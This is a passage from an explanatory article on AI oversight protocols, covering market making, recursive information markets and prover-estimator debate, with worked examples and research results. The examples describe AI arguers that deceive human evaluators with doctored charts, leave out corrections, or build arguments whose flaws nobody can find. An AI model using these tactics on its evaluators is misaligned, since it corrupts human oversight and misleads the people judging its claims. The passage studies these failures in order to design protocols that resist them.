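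The developers then keep the predictor and discard the arguer. A well-trained predictor should predict 0.85 immediately, because the arguer could have exploited any lower prediction.

The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where tickets pay out if some event happens. A trader who can influence the event profits most by pushing its probability as far as possible from the current price. If the price is stable, it already reflects everything such traders could do. Here the event is the person's final answer, and the arguments influence it.

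Hubinger requires both models to care only about the current step. An arguer that planned ahead could first show a doctored chart that moves the prediction from 0.3 to 0.1, then expose the chart and present the real readings, moving it to 0.85. Those moves add up to 0.95, while honestly presenting the real readings from the start would move the prediction by only 0.55. He also suggests letting each new arguer question a saved copy of the previous one and inspect its internal workings to expose lies.

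### Where a stable belief can go wrong

Several commenters on the post object that the arguments a person finds most persuasive need not be correct. The first argument might even persuade the person to stop reading, which would make the prediction stable immediately. Hubinger agrees that some false arguments may convince a person more than any true ones, even after the person has heard every possible counterargument. He expects the result to be somewhat better than in a debate between two AI systems, because the person hears from more than two sides, but says he doesn't hold this view strongly.

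Another objection is that some arguments would be very long. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. Presenting every addition would take about as many steps as there are numbers. Hubinger proposes letting the arguer cite the predictor's own answers. The arguer says that the predictor gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second half, and the person only has to add x and y. If the predictor is right about short lists, it can learn to be right about longer ones.

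But the person then has to trust answers that nobody has checked, and these can support each other in a circle. A commenter gives the example of a predictor that believes 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. In a realistic case, the sums would be too long for the person to check. As with full trust, a wrong answer can therefore be a fixed point. Hubinger replies that, at least in theory, the person could insist that every argument rest on simpler cases. The commenter doubts that people could do this in practice, and outside arithmetic it is often unclear which case is simpler.

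There may also be no stable belief. If 100 numbers sum to about 1,000, an arguer might claim to have picked two of them at random, 20 and 30, and estimate the total at 2,500. If some argument can always move the person away from any answer, even the right one, the predictions will keep changing. Hubinger expects another argument to undo a misleading one, so there would be no reason to mislead. The commenter points out that this works only if both arguments fit within the time allowed.

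Some beliefs might take far too long to settle. Another commenter asks what the predictor would do if an educated person in 1690 were asked a question like "Is liberal democracy a good idea?", which people have debated for centuries without agreeing. Hubinger says he would train only on questions where the predictions converge, but that nobody yet knows how a model would handle questions that take longer to converge than any it saw in training.

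### An experiment with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on 16 language models. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued against it. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers then compared the final answer with the first on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

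Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3-8B had the biggest consistent gains, at 11 to 18 percentage points. Larger or stronger models often gained little. The change for GPT-4.1 ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.5, and gpt-oss-120b got slightly worse on four of the five sets.

These results are only weak evidence for market making. The predictor didn't have to foresee a person's final belief, so the experiment tested whether objections help a model improve its own answers. The comparison with the first answer doesn't separate the effect of the objections from that of having another try. The stopping rule was also loose, since it counted probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 as settled even though they fall on both sides of 0.5. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but they assumed that both copies argued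 in good faith and didn't test an arguer that was trying to deceive.

### Paying for information after the corrections arrive

The timing of the reward also matters. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows how paying for immediate persuasion discourages corrections. Suppose the evaluator's belief starts at 0.1 and a high gauge reading raises it to 0.4 (figures adapted from the paper to a different road). The model also has information that the gauge has been unreliable lately, and disclosing this would lower the belief to 0.2.

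Suppose the evaluator rewards information by how much, after seeing it, it expects its logarithmic score to have improved. The reward is 0.31 for the reading alone and only 0.04 for the reading with the warning, so the model gets a higher reward by leaving out the warning.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's alternative is to wait until nobody has anything to add and then value every message using the evaluator's final belief. If another model supplies the warning, the final belief is 0.2. The bare reading is then worth −0.05, because it moved the evaluator too far, and the warning is worth 0.09. A model that expects to be corrected does better by giving both facts at once, which is worth 0.04. They describe this method as generalising market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts.

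In equilibrium, the first model gives the most valuable message that nobody can profitably overturn, and the others stay silent. But this message may not be the best one. Suppose a true claim has a misleading rebuttal that carries a small penalty, and answering the rebuttal carries a penalty of 100. The model then won't make the claim, because the penalty for defending it is too large.

They also propose the recursive inspection protocol, a version for buying information that already exists. A language model inspects an offer for the buyer and can buy information about that offer, then inspect and buy information about that information, up to a fixed depth. The final decision uses everything bought along the way. In their example, a buyer learns that legumes are toxic and then that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the second fact only to judge the first and then forgot it, it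 would choose rice, although boiled legumes are healthier. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the offers will be expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only the information it has paid for. The theorem assumes a perfectly rational buyer. The paper includes a working server but doesn't measure how truthful the results are.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

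Debate has a related problem with arguments that take a lot of computation to answer. In a recursive debate, one AI system splits a claim into smaller claims, its opponent picks one to challenge, and they continue until a person can check what is left. Suppose a huge number is the product of two primes, but a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But finding the false claim would require factoring the number, so an opponent who can't do that has only a one in ten chance of challenging it.

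Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new parts. The prover gains if these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
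5. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

For the false claim about the prime, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten smaller claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either. If it picks a claim and says that 0.9 is too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1, but once in ten it loses 0.9. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator has defended itself without finding the flaw.

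### The estimator as a defensive forecaster

Apart from a scaling factor, the prover's reward in each round is s(y − p), where s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". This is also Skeptic's gain in the forecasting game. Because the prover's strategy is fixed before the estimator responds, the estimator is in the same position as a defensive forecaster facing a known bettor.

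The proof starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers equal probability. If a test based on the prover's strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference, then looks for another such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this process ends after a limited number of adjustments. The final estimator satisfies outcome indistinguishability, which means that on average the prover can gain almost nothing by challenging it.

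A forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test they know in advance for much the same reason. This is a problem for anyone trying to identify experts, but here it protects the estimator, which only needs to be as uncertain as the prover about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists and needn't be much larger than the prover. They don't provide a practical way to build it, because their construction compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which would take far too much computing to find. The estimator would have to be learned through training, so they recommend updating it several times for each update of the prover. They haven't yet tested this on language models.

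### Why correct arguments must be stable

An honest prover has trouble if its argument depends on every part being true. Suppose the number really is prime, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. The estimator rejects this true claim by making a small error on each of the ten smaller claims, all of which are true. The prover can challenge only one of those probabilities, which is off by just 0.1.

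Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being misjudged, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part can be enough to overturn the conclusion for certain. A claim supported by 200 out of 300 studies is more stable. Fifty of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so the chance of error in each must reach 25% before the conclusion can be overturned for certain, which gives ρ = 4.

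The protocol makes rewards ρ times larger at each level, so catching the estimator late makes up for everything the honest prover lost earlier. An honest prover that has a stable argument with d levels of splitting, and knows the answer to every smaller claim, is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover that is right on only 80% of questions can expect at most 80% of that, plus a small error term, against the best estimator. This upper limit holds even if the argument is unstable, so instability can cause the protocol to reject true claims but doesn't help false ones.

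Unstable arguments also require more judging, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. With six levels, ρ^d is about 4,000 when ρ = 4 and a million when ρ = 10. Long mathematical proofs are an example of unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those by computer and using the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

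The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The preprint defined stability by changes in each claim's probability given the answers to other claims, while the new version uses each claim's overall probability. The two can differ greatly. If exactly one of ten claims is false, each has an overall probability of 0.1 of being false, but once the first nine turn out to be true, the tenth is certain to be false. The prover can challenge only an overall probability, so the definition has to limit the damage that small errors in overall probabilities can do.

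### When argument brings the evaluator closer to the truth

In market making, the model's target is the evaluator's final belief, b\*, instead of the first one. By the same formula as before, the penalty for honestly reporting r is (r − b\*)² higher than for reporting b\*. The table applies this to the road, where r = 0.9.

| What the evaluator hears | Final belief | Extra penalty for honestly reporting 0.9 |
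|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Gauge readings that it can check | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| A doctored chart, then its exposure and the real readings | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| A doctored chart that nobody can expose | 0.1 | 0.64 |

Argument almost removes the reward for copying in the middle two rows, because the evaluator's belief ends up close to what the gauges support. In the last row, the reward for copying is larger than without argument, and the model copies a belief that another model planted in the evaluator.

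Which row applies depends on whether true claims are easier to defend than false ones. They probably are in the road example, where the evaluator can look up the readings or send somebody to the river. This is less likely if a debater loses more by rebutting a claim than it gains, or if the evaluator accepts a claim because the model made it. Prover-estimator debate doesn't require anyone to find the flaw in a false argument, but it still relies on the person being right about the smallest claims. If a person predictably misreads a certain gauge, both debaters do best by predicting the misreading.

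An argument can also stop too early because nobody knows the missing fact. If every model and the evaluator use the same outdated map, which shows the road a metre higher than it is, none of the models will point out the error. The prediction will then settle on a wrong answer and stay there until the river rises.
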